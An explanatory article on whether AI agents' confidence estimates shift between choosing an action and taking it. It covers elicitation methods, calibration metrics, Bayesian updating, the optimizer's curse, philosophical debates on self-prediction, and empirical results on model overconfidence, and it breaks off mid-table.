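# Do AI agents' confidence estimates change between choosing an action and having taken it?

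## What is an agent's confidence, and when can it be asked for?

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions. The model reads the task, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a file edit, a search or a command. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or uses up its budget. The full record of reasoning, actions and results from one attempt is its trajectory. An agent's confidence is the probability it gives that the attempt, or some part of it, will turn out right. People who deploy agents want that number to decide which tasks to hand over, when to step in, and whether to accept finished work unchecked.

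An agent's confidence estimate depends on when somebody asks for it. The estimate can change between when the agent chooses an action and when it has taken it, and the change alone does not show whether the agent learned something in between.

### One task, from issue to patch

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who wants an agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code is written, the estimated chance of success is 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points to the cause. The estimate is 78% partway through the work, and a reviewing agent gives 92% once the patch is complete, but the patch fails. All three estimates come from agents that only estimate and don't write the patch, though in the experiments both kinds of agent run on the same model.

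Those figures sample a longer timeline. On this task one could ask for a probability at five points:

1. Before any attempt, when the agent has the issue text and perhaps read access to the code.
2. After weighing options, when it has compared, say, adding a missing method with rewriting the code that calls it, and has picked neither.
3. After announcing a choice, when it has written that it will add the method and every file is still unchanged.
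4. After executing the choice, when the edit is in place and nobody has tested it.
5. After feedback, when a test run or an error message has come back.

Almost nothing happens between points 2 and 3 except the choice itself. Between points 3 and 4, the agent sees its edit written out in full, which can be informative. Even at point 5, the agent may still have something to estimate, because feedback is often partial and its own tests may pass while the tests that determine success stay hidden. From here on, "estimate before acting" means one given before any attempt, and "estimate after acting" means one given after the action but before the true result is known.

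The first point, before the agent acts, is hard to isolate. Many current models reason at length in hidden text before they reply, and on a short task they can solve the whole problem there, so the "before" estimate may come after an attempt. For this reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut set the reasoning budget to zero on single-step coding tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). This is less of a problem on longer tasks, which an agent cannot finish without calling tools. Kaddour and colleagues let their "before" agent read and search the repository but not edit or run anything.

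### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the agent for an estimate, called its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues gave agents 70 tool calls per software task and, after each call, asked how likely they were to resolve the issue with the calls that remained. This method works with any model that replies in text, takes little compute, and can be used at all five points.

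An agent can be asked for its confidence at different points in a step. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three placements: alongside each tool call, in tags after the reasoning but before the call, and in a separate query after each step. The tags come before the action and the separate query comes after it, so a study that treats the two as interchangeable mixes confidence before acting with confidence after acting. The handling of missing answers can also affect the results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) records a neutral 50% whenever the confidence tag is missing or malformed. This is a reasonable default, but it would produce an apparent shift in confidence if tags went missing more often late in a run.

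A larger worry is that the confidence a model reports may depend on how it is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) elicited confidence from five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those cases. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier systems.

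Barkan and colleagues report a more encouraging result for larger models. In a game where agents accepted or declined paid coding contracts, their decisions almost always followed a threshold on their own stated confidence. However, the prompt asked for the confidence figure and then the decision on a single line, which favours agreement between the two. Stated figures are also coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that numbers sampled as text collapse in practice to a handful of distinct values, so a move from 85% to 90% may be only one step on the scale an agent uses.

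### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Log-probability confidence uses these probabilities instead of a confidence estimate that the model writes out. For a one-word answer, the confidence is the probability of that word, so a model that assigns 0.9 to "Paris" is 90% confident in that answer.

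Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showing a model a question with a proposed answer, and called the resulting probability P(True). *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) applies the same method to finished customer-service runs, with a prompt that allows only the word TRUE or FALSE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid method. The model begins writing a decimal, and its confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next, which gives a finer estimate than a single sampled figure. For example, if the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, and each digit stands for the middle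 of its range, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

These token-based readings are not substitutes for stated confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the two measure different things, and token-based readings have additional problems when used with agents.

The most obvious problem with using token probabilities as a measure of confidence is that longer actions score lower. The probability of a whole action is the product of its token probabilities, and 200 tokens at 0.99 each multiply to 0.13. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), where a second model scored the agents' actions, this product stayed near zero on the harder tasks because those tasks called for longer actions. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length, but the result can still predict success poorly. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026)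 tested aggregate token probability on interactive coding tasks of up to ten turns, using three open models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. Across nine pairings of model and task type, the chance that a successful run scored above a failed one ranged from 45% to 70%, where a coin toss gives 50%.

Part of the reason is that token probability measures how likely the agent was to generate the text of an action, while success depends on what the action does. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two different database queries can return the same result, so a low probability for one of them may mean only that there were several good ways to proceed. Token probabilities also don't account for an unreliable tool or an outdated search result.

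Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. By the time it writes its answer, its reasoning has usually reached that answer already, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict whether or not they are right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, from models that read images as well as text, the correct length is 2 inches, but the reasoning drifts towards 3 and the probability of "3" rises above what it was without any reasoning. The token probability then tracks agreement with the model's own reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds a related pattern in text-only models, whose final answer tends to become the preferred one abruptly, partway through the reasoning. A verdict token avoids the length problem, but its probability also depends on the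 reasoning that precedes it, and Welch and colleagues got mixed results with it. Providers of many commercial models also hide the reasoning tokens, so outside researchers cannot reconstruct the context they would need to measure how likely the action was.

For these reasons most work on whole tasks relies on stated confidence, and so does most of what follows.

### Scoring the estimates

In this invented example, an agent gives an estimate for each of ten tasks and succeeds at three. Every estimate is 40 points lower in the last two columns.

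| Task | Estimate | Result | Squared error | Lowered estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | success | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 90% | success | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 90% | failure | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 |
| D | 90% | failure | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 |
| E | 70% | success | 0.09 | 30% | 0.49 |
| F | 70% | failure | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| G | 70% | failure | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
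| H | 70% | failure | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| I | 50% | failure | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| J | 50% | failure | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |

Estimates are calibrated if, for every probability *p*, a fraction *p* of the tasks given that estimate succeed. Here the tasks at 90% succeeded half the time, those at 70% a quarter of the time, and those at 50% never. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the estimates into groups, takes the gap between average estimate and success rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of tasks. This gives 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.44. Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the success rate, when that is positive, or 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44. The two figures match because the estimates are too high in every group. If they were too low in some groups, the errors would partly cancel in the overconfidence figure but still count in the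 ECE.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures, whatever the average estimate. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random success got a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counting half. Three successes and seven failures make 21 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs and the two tie in 7, so the AUROC is (12 + 3.5) / 21, or 0.74, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

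The Brier score is the mean squared error, 3.70 / 10 = 0.37, and lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination together.

| Measure | Original | Lowered by 40 points | 30% for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Lowering every estimate by the same amount nearly removes the calibration error but does not change the AUROC, because the tasks stay in the same order. The Brier score equals a calibration term plus a term fixed by the overall success rate, minus a resolution term that measures how well the estimates separate likely successes from likely failures. Lowering the estimates reduces the calibration term from 0.195 to 0.003 and leaves the other two at 0.210 and 0.035, so the Brier score falls from 0.370 to 0.178.

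As the last column shows, an agent that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but of no use for choosing which patch to check. Mammen and colleagues measured something close to this on Python tasks with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. Kaddour and colleagues found a nearly uniform shift when they told a GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer to hunt for bugs. Its estimates fell by 0.11 on working patches and 0.12 on broken ones, and ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC did not improve. A study of shifts in confidence therefore needs both measures, because a fall during a task can improve ECE without improving AUROC.

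In long tasks, runs end at different times, so the average confidence at step 40 covers only the runs that reach step 40. The average may change between steps only because different tasks remain. Lin and colleagues recommend scoring each checkpoint separately and reporting how many runs it contains. Barkan and colleagues instead carried each finished run's last estimate forward, which keeps the set of tasks constant.

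### From "do I know?" to "did it work?"

Kadavath and colleagues already measured a model's confidence at two different moments. P(True) was the probability that a proposed answer was correct. P(IK), for "I know", was the probability that the model would answer correctly, estimated before it had proposed an answer. To train models to estimate P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and taught models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict the share that were right. The largest model separated trivia questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. This fell to 0.61 on a word-prediction task outside its training. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still pair a question before the answer with one after it.

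Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), "I succeed", which is the probability that an agent running on a particular model completes a task, given the information available at the time of asking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* asks for this probability at every step, always for the whole episode. It argues that a long task allows many acceptable next actions, so "was this step correct?" often has no clear answer. Multiplying estimates for individual steps can also give the wrong probability for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads. An estimate of 50% is right for each step, but their product is 25%, while the true chance of finishing is 50%.

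Even when confidence is about the whole task, three questions are easy to confuse: "Will I succeed?", "Would I succeed if I did A?" and "Will A, which I have done, succeed?" Suppose fix A would work with probability 80% and fix B with probability 40%, and the agent has a 75% chance of picking A. The answer to "Will I succeed?" is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Once the agent picks A, the answer rises to 80%, although its opinion of A has not changed. The answer to "Would I succeed if I did A?" was already 80% before the choice, so it is the better baseline for comparing confidence before and after choosing. This question can be asked about actions nobody has taken yet, as in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), where models forecast how an idea will perform before anyone runs it.

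The question "Will A, which I have done, succeed?" is different again, because A is now a particular patch, including any typos, rather than a plan. The question may also exclude later repairs. When Barkan and colleagues ask for an estimate during the work, it covers anything the agent might still fix with its remaining calls, but when they ask after submission, it covers only the edits as they stand. Some of the difference between confidence estimates made before and after acting can therefore come from the change in the question.

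An agent's estimate can rise even when the question stays the same. The rise may be legitimate updating, where the agent has gained information since the last estimate that justifies the new one. It may be choice-supportive bias, where the agent becomes more confident in an option because it chose that option, without new evidence. Or it may be inconsistency, where neither evidence nor the choice explains the difference, and the cause is something like sampling noise or the prompt's layout.

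## How should confidence change when a choice becomes an act?

Judging whether a rise in confidence is biased requires knowing how much a rational agent's confidence would have risen in the same position. Probability theory gives this amount, which is often not zero.

### Conditioning on the act

The standard rule for changing one's probabilities is conditionalisation. As Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, states it, an agent that learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should give any claim X the probability it previously gave to X on the assumption that E is true:

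P_new(X) = P(X | E)

An agent's own act can be E. If the agent learns from doing A only that it has done A, its estimate after acting should equal its earlier estimate of how likely it was to succeed if it did A.

Take again an agent that is choosing between two fixes. It will pick A with probability 0.6, and A works with probability 0.7. Otherwise it will pick B, which works with probability 0.4. Before the choice, its chance of success is

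P(success) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58

Once the agent picks A, its estimate should rise by 12 points, to 0.70, even if the agent is unbiased. If it picks B, its estimate should drop by 18 points, to 0.40. In 100 such tasks, about 60 estimates would rise by 12 points and 40 would fall by 18, and the total change would be zero.

Researchers could easily mistake the rise for choice-supportive bias if they had the agent answer "Will I succeed?" before and after, and included only runs where it took the better option. The size of the error depends on how predictable the choice is. An agent that picks A 95% of the time should start at 0.685, so the choice explains a rise of only 1.5 points.

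The rule applies only if the agent learns nothing new by acting. If an agent plans a one-line fix but discovers while writing it that the change touches six files, its estimate should fall below 0.70 before any test has run.

### Adding the result of a test

Now suppose the agent has applied fix A and runs some tests. The tests pass with probability 0.95 if the patch is right and 0.40 if it is wrong. The overall chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. Bayes' rule gives the new estimates:

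P(right | pass) = (0.7 × 0.95) / 0.785 ≈ 0.85

P(right | fail) = (0.7 × 0.05) / 0.215 ≈ 0.16

How much passing the tests should raise the agent's confidence in its patch depends on how often a wrong patch would also pass. If the agent wrote the tests itself and a wrong patch would pass them 85% of the time, a pass should raise its estimate only from 0.70 to 0.72.

Before the tests run, the agent doesn't know which result it will get, but it can work out the average of the two possible estimates. This is 0.785 × 0.847 + 0.215 × 0.163 = 0.70, its present estimate. The same holds for any evidence. Let *e* stand for each possible result in turn. The expected later probability of success is the sum, over all results, of

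P(*e*) × P(success | *e*) = P(success and *e*)

Exactly one result will occur, so adding these terms gives P(success), the probability the agent started with. A rational agent's expected future probability therefore equals its present one, which is called the martingale property. If the agent expected to become more confident later, it would already have a reason to be more confident now.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' reasoning against the martingale property, written as E[Δb | b_prior = *p*] = 0 for every *p*, where Δb is the change in belief. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is a closely related rule in philosophy. As Hájek states it, a person's current probability for a claim should equal their expectation of the probability they will give it at any later time.

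The table follows the two-fix example from start to finish, with the same tests for both fixes.

| Path | Chance of this path | Before choosing | After choosing | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tests pass | 0.471 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A, tests fail | 0.129 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| B, tests pass | 0.248 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| B, tests fail | 0.152 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

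The average stays at 0.58, although confidence changes along every path. The property also doesn't require rises and falls to be equally common. After fix A, confidence rises in 78.5% of runs, by about 15 points, and falls in the rest, by about 54. Someone who watched a handful of runs would probably see confidence rise in most of them, and that would not be a sign of error. But if the evaluator drops the failures, the average over the remaining runs will be higher than the starting average, even for a perfectly rational agent. This can happen when the evaluator records confidence only at submission, after the agent has repaired whatever the tests caught.

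The property is also hard to apply to data because the expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, while an evaluator averages over what actually happens. Suppose the agent gives fix A a probability of 0.70, but such fixes really work 30% of the time. The tests will pass in only 56.5% of runs, and the agent's average estimate will fall from 0.70 to 0.55, even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly each time. A predictable change across many tasks therefore shows that there is an error, but the error may be in the starting estimate rather than the update.

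### Why an honest estimate may fall after a choice

Picking an option can itself create overconfidence. An agent's estimates contain errors, so if it picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate on average, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own.

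The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option and believes its estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and an agent independently estimates each at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance, so its estimates are right on average. It then chooses the action with the higher estimate. In three cases out of four, at least one action gets a 0.7, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent reassesses the chosen action with new, independent errors, its estimate averages 0.5. Its average confidence has fallen by 10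 percentage points and now matches the true success rate.

Confidence in the rejected action moves the opposite way, from an average of 0.4 to 0.5. Choice-supportive bias would raise confidence in the chosen action, which can cancel the downward correction. An agent that reports 0.6 both before and after choosing may look stable even though a 10-point bias has offset a 10-point correction.

The curse gets worse with more options. With five actions of this kind, the winning estimate averages 0.69, although every action still succeeds half the time. An agent that drafts many patches and submits the one it rates highest is therefore especially prone to it. Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a finding Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of the paper's simulation figures. This makes sense because an option that is far better than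 the rest wins whether its estimate is too high or too low.

Reassessing an action after taking it helps only if the agent doesn't repeat the errors behind its first estimate. An agent that misread the issue the first time will probably misread it again, so its estimate may stay at 0.7 and still be wrong. If the estimate doesn't fall, that doesn't show it was sound to begin with.

This is consistent with the martingale property, which rules out an expected fall, if the agent allows for its own errors before choosing. In the two-action example, both actions succeed half the time whatever the estimate is, so an estimate of 0.7 carries no information and a rational agent would report 0.5 from the start.

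In most real cases an estimate carries some information, and the right correction is partial. A statistics blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the mean of that distribution. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

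corrected = *m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *m* is the average true value, τ is the spread of the true values, and σ is the spread of the errors. When the two spreads are equal, *w* is one half, and an estimate of 0.7 around a mean of 0.5 becomes 0.6. After this correction, the highest estimate is no longer expected to fall once the agent has picked it. When confidence falls predictably after a choice, it may be because the agent never corrected its earlier estimate, in which case the later estimate is better.

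### When the choice is evidence

Unlike in the examples so far, an agent's choice is sometimes evidence about whether A works, because the choice came from thinking that the agent can no longer see.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, modelled how acting affects people's confidence in simple judgements, such as whether a pattern is moving left or right. In their model, one internal signal determines the response and a second signal feeds the confidence judgement. Both signals are noisy readings of the truth, and their errors are correlated. The first signal is not directly available to the confidence judgement, but the response is, and it provides evidence of what the first signal probably was. Fleming and Daw describe this inference as computationally equivalent to inferring how well another person has done.

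Take the case where the second signal is exactly neutral. Before responding, the person should give "right" a probability of 0.5. After responding "right", the person should give it

Φ( √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two signals' errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This assumes that both signals are equally noisy and that the first one gives the right answer 84% of the time.)

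| Correlation between the signals | Confidence after responding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

With no correlation, the response is as informative as a report from an independent observer who is right 84% of the time. The response adds nothing if the correlation is perfect, because the person already has all the information that went into it.

A response can also contradict the second signal, and confidence in the response can then drop below 0.5, as when people notice a slip the moment they make it. Fleming and Daw's simulations predict that people who rate their confidence after responding will separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than people who rate it beforehand, and will be less confident on average. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments with human participants that mostly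 fit these predictions. Knowing the response improved this separation in both experiments and lowered average confidence in the second.

How much a language model should learn from seeing its own earlier answer depends on how much of the computation behind that answer it can repeat. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick one of two latitudes for a city without writing out any reasoning. In a second turn, the models saw the question again with either their first answer or "xx" in its place. Because the question is still visible, a model can redo the whole computation that produced its answer. The answer was also a random draw from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives option b a probability of 0.7, seeing that b was drawn is no more informative than seeing the result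 of a weighted coin toss when you already know the weights.

The second prompt is worded differently, so the two computations are not quite identical and the first answer may carry a little information. With a correlation of 0.95, the formula above raises an undecided model's confidence from 0.50 to 0.56, and a much larger rise would be hard to justify.

An agent can rationally become much more confident just from seeing which action it chose, if it reasoned at length and the surrounding program then removed that reasoning from its context. Suppose a quick look at two fixes leaves the agent at 50%, but after long reasoning it picks the right one 80% of the time. If it now sees only a note that it picked A, its confidence in A should rise to 80%. If the quick look had instead given A only a 30% chance, and the errors of the quick look and the long reasoning are independent, the note should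 still raise its confidence in A to 63%. If the reasoning is still in view and the agent can follow it, the note should add almost nothing.

In principle, this lets us separate evidence from bias. If an agent judges itself by the same computation it uses to judge others, it should learn as much from "another instance of this model reasoned for an hour and picked A" as from "you reasoned for an hour and picked A". Any extra confidence in the second case comes from having made the choice rather than from evidence.

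The agent also needs to know how good its reasoning is. In a later review, Fleming describes confidence in one's own decisions as an inference from a model of the world and of one's own mind, either of which may be wrong. If an agent believes its long reasoning is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 55%, it will become far too confident when it sees what it chose. This overconfidence comes from a mistaken belief about its own reliability, although it looks like choice-supportive bias. The agent would make the same mistake about a choice made by another instance of the same model.

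A choice can also carry information about the task. Suppose half of all issues are clear and half are obscure, and fix A works 90% of the time on clear ones and 50% on obscure ones. The agent can't tell which kind it has until it reads the code, and it picks A only for clear issues. Before reading the code, it should answer 70% to "Would A work here?" and 90% to "If I end up picking A, will it work?" Once it has picked A, the right estimate is still 90%. An evaluator who used the first question as the baseline would find a 20-point rise that looks like bias. The evaluator can avoid this by asking the second question, or by asking the first only after the agent has read the code and weighed its options.

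### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

In the first example, the agent assigned a probability of 0.6 to picking A. Some philosophers deny that an agent can sensibly hold such a probability while it is still deciding. As Isaac Levi puts it, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. On the weak version, a deliberating agent can't assign any of its options a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, it can't assign them any probabilities at all.

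One of Spohn's arguments concerns bets. Many theorists define a person's probability for a claim by the odds at which the person would bet on it. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4 units of value, and somebody offers it a bet that it will do A. In Rabinowicz's example, a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain the agent 5 if it did A, which outweighs its preference for B, so it should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain it only 2, so it should refuse. Since the odds are the same in both cases, the agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't reveal a probability that it will do A.

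Levi's argument starts with an agent that prefers A to B and is offered a bet that it will do A. The agent can take the bet and then do A, so it will lose nothing at any price up to the full payout. If fair betting odds are probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will do A. But on Levi's view, an option that an agent is certain it won't take is no longer open to it. Only A is left, so the rules of rational choice have no other option to rule out.

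Rabinowicz and Hájek both answer that probabilities are not betting odds, at least where the bet affects the outcome. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. The bet would change his probability, so it can't measure what that probability was before. Hájek adds that a rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally, and that it may not yet have worked out which option is best.

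In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replied that he had never called such probabilities incoherent without further assumptions. He claims they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", since an agent chooses an option for its expected results, not because the agent is likely to choose it. Spohn makes the same point. Rabinowicz had already suggested some uses for them, such as spending less time on options one is unlikely to take.

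Hájek's objection from conditionalisation is the most directly relevant to changes in confidence over time. If an agent has a probability for its choice in the morning, loses it when it starts to deliberate and regains it when it decides, neither change is a response to evidence. The Reflection Principle also fails, because a probability that won't exist has no expected value.

James Joyce, another critic of Levi, thinks these probabilities play a role in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his view that an agent grows more confident that it will decide on A as A comes to look better, and decides when it becomes certain. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent may set aside evidence about what it usually does. Liu and Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about words, because Joyce counts an intention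 that is still forming as a kind of belief, while the tradition going back to Frank Ramsey does not.

The dispute has limited bearing on measuring confidence, because both sides accept conditional probabilities. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities for acts. Levi endorses theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences if the agent takes it. Liu and Price quote Ramsey's remark that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* "without a definite degree of belief in *p*". An evaluator who asks "If you apply fix A, how likely is it to work?" is asking a question that Levi, Spohn and their critics all allow. The only adjustment conditionalisation needs is to treat P(success | A) as basic, as Hájek recommends on other grounds, because the textbook definition, P(success and A) divided by P(A), has no value if P(A)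 has none.

The question "Will I succeed?" doesn't escape so easily. Rabinowicz notes that an agent with an overall probability of success, and a probability of success for each option, has thereby fixed the probability of its own choice. With two options,

P(A) = [P(success) − P(success | B)] / [P(success | A) − P(success | B)]

In the first example this gives (0.58 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.6. The strong thesis therefore implies that a deliberating agent has no overall estimate either.

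An evaluator can check a language model's implied probability of picking A by running the model on the same prompt many times and counting how often it picks A. Neither Levi nor Spohn objects to an observer assigning probabilities to what somebody else will do. If a model's three estimates imply that it will pick A 60% of the time and it picks A in 95 runs out of 100, the model has misjudged either its own behaviour or its chances of success. Some sets of estimates can be shown to be inconsistent without repeated runs. If A and B are the only options, a model that gives A a 0.70 chance of success, B 0.40 and its overall success 0.75 has contradicted itself, because no mixture of 0.70 and 0.40 can exceed 0.70.

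## How do models' estimates differ before, during and after the work?

If a rational agent starts with accurate beliefs, its average confidence over many tasks should stay the same as it works. Language models' average confidence often shifts by tens of percentage points, and the direction differs between studies.

### Before and after answering a question

In the simplest studies, each task is a single question, and the model isn't told whether its answer was right. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had chatbots and people play three guessing games. One involved naming what a sketch showed, and the other two involved either-or trivia questions. Each player did a few practice items with feedback, predicted its score for the main round, played that round without feedback, and then estimated how it had scored. Each chatbot played the sketch game 30 times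 and each trivia game 100 times.

| Game | Player | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| 22 questions on popular culture | People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
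| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| 30 questions on an unnamed university | People | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 14.1 |

The chatbots' average estimates rose in eight of ten cases, although ChatGPT-4o's two rises were tiny. Only Haiku's fell. People's estimates fell in all three games. The oddest result came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which predicted that it would recognise half of the sketches, recognised fewer than one in twenty, and afterwards put its score at 14 out of 20.

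Cash and colleagues conclude that most of these chatbots fail to learn from doing a task. The two Sonnet rows complicate this, because they show that becoming more confident after answering can make a model's estimate either more or less accurate. Both models' estimates rose by about one question. The rise improved Sonnet 3.5's calibration, because it had started two questions too low, but worsened that of Sonnet 3.7, which had started about right.

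The players also hadn't seen the main-round questions when they made their first estimate. If those questions looked easier than the practice ones, a rational player would raise its estimate in every run, because every run used the same questions. A consistent rise over 100 runs is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems, though this doesn't justify Gemini's 14 out of 20.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) removes this difference by showing the model the questions in both conditions. In one, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. In the other, it answered ten questions and estimated in the same reply how many it had got right. The main models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024. On expert-level science questions, all three had a lower expected calibration error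 (ECE) when they didn't answer. On physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE was 65 points when it answered and 17 when it didn't, and GPT-4o's was 32 and 21.

On easy material, calibration was worse when the models didn't answer. In college biology, where Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet got about 90% right, their ECE was 17 points without answers, compared with 5 and 8 points with them. Both models gave lower estimates when they didn't answer, more or less regardless of difficulty, which helps on questions where they were overconfident and hurts where their confidence was justified. GPT-4o differed in that its estimates also followed difficulty more closely when it didn't answer.

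The largest gap came from GPT-4o on 100 short factual questions, of which it got 36% right in both conditions. Its average estimate was 25% without answering and 78% after answering. If the model had learned something useful from its own answers, its estimate would have moved from 25% towards 36%, and not far past it, so new information can't account for the 53-point difference. The cause could be a bias in favour of answers it had just given or the change in wording from "how many you can answer" to "how many were answered correctly", but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

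More recent results suggest the opposite. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for a probability that their answer to each question would be correct, both before and after answering. The questions came from nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical problems. For the first estimate, Kale told the model not to solve the problem but to think briefly about the problem's complexity and how the model might fail. For the second, the model solved the problem and Kale then asked, in a further prompt, how likely its answer was to be correct. Across the 21 combinations of model and subject, ECE was lower after answering in 19 and AUROC was higher in 20.

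| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

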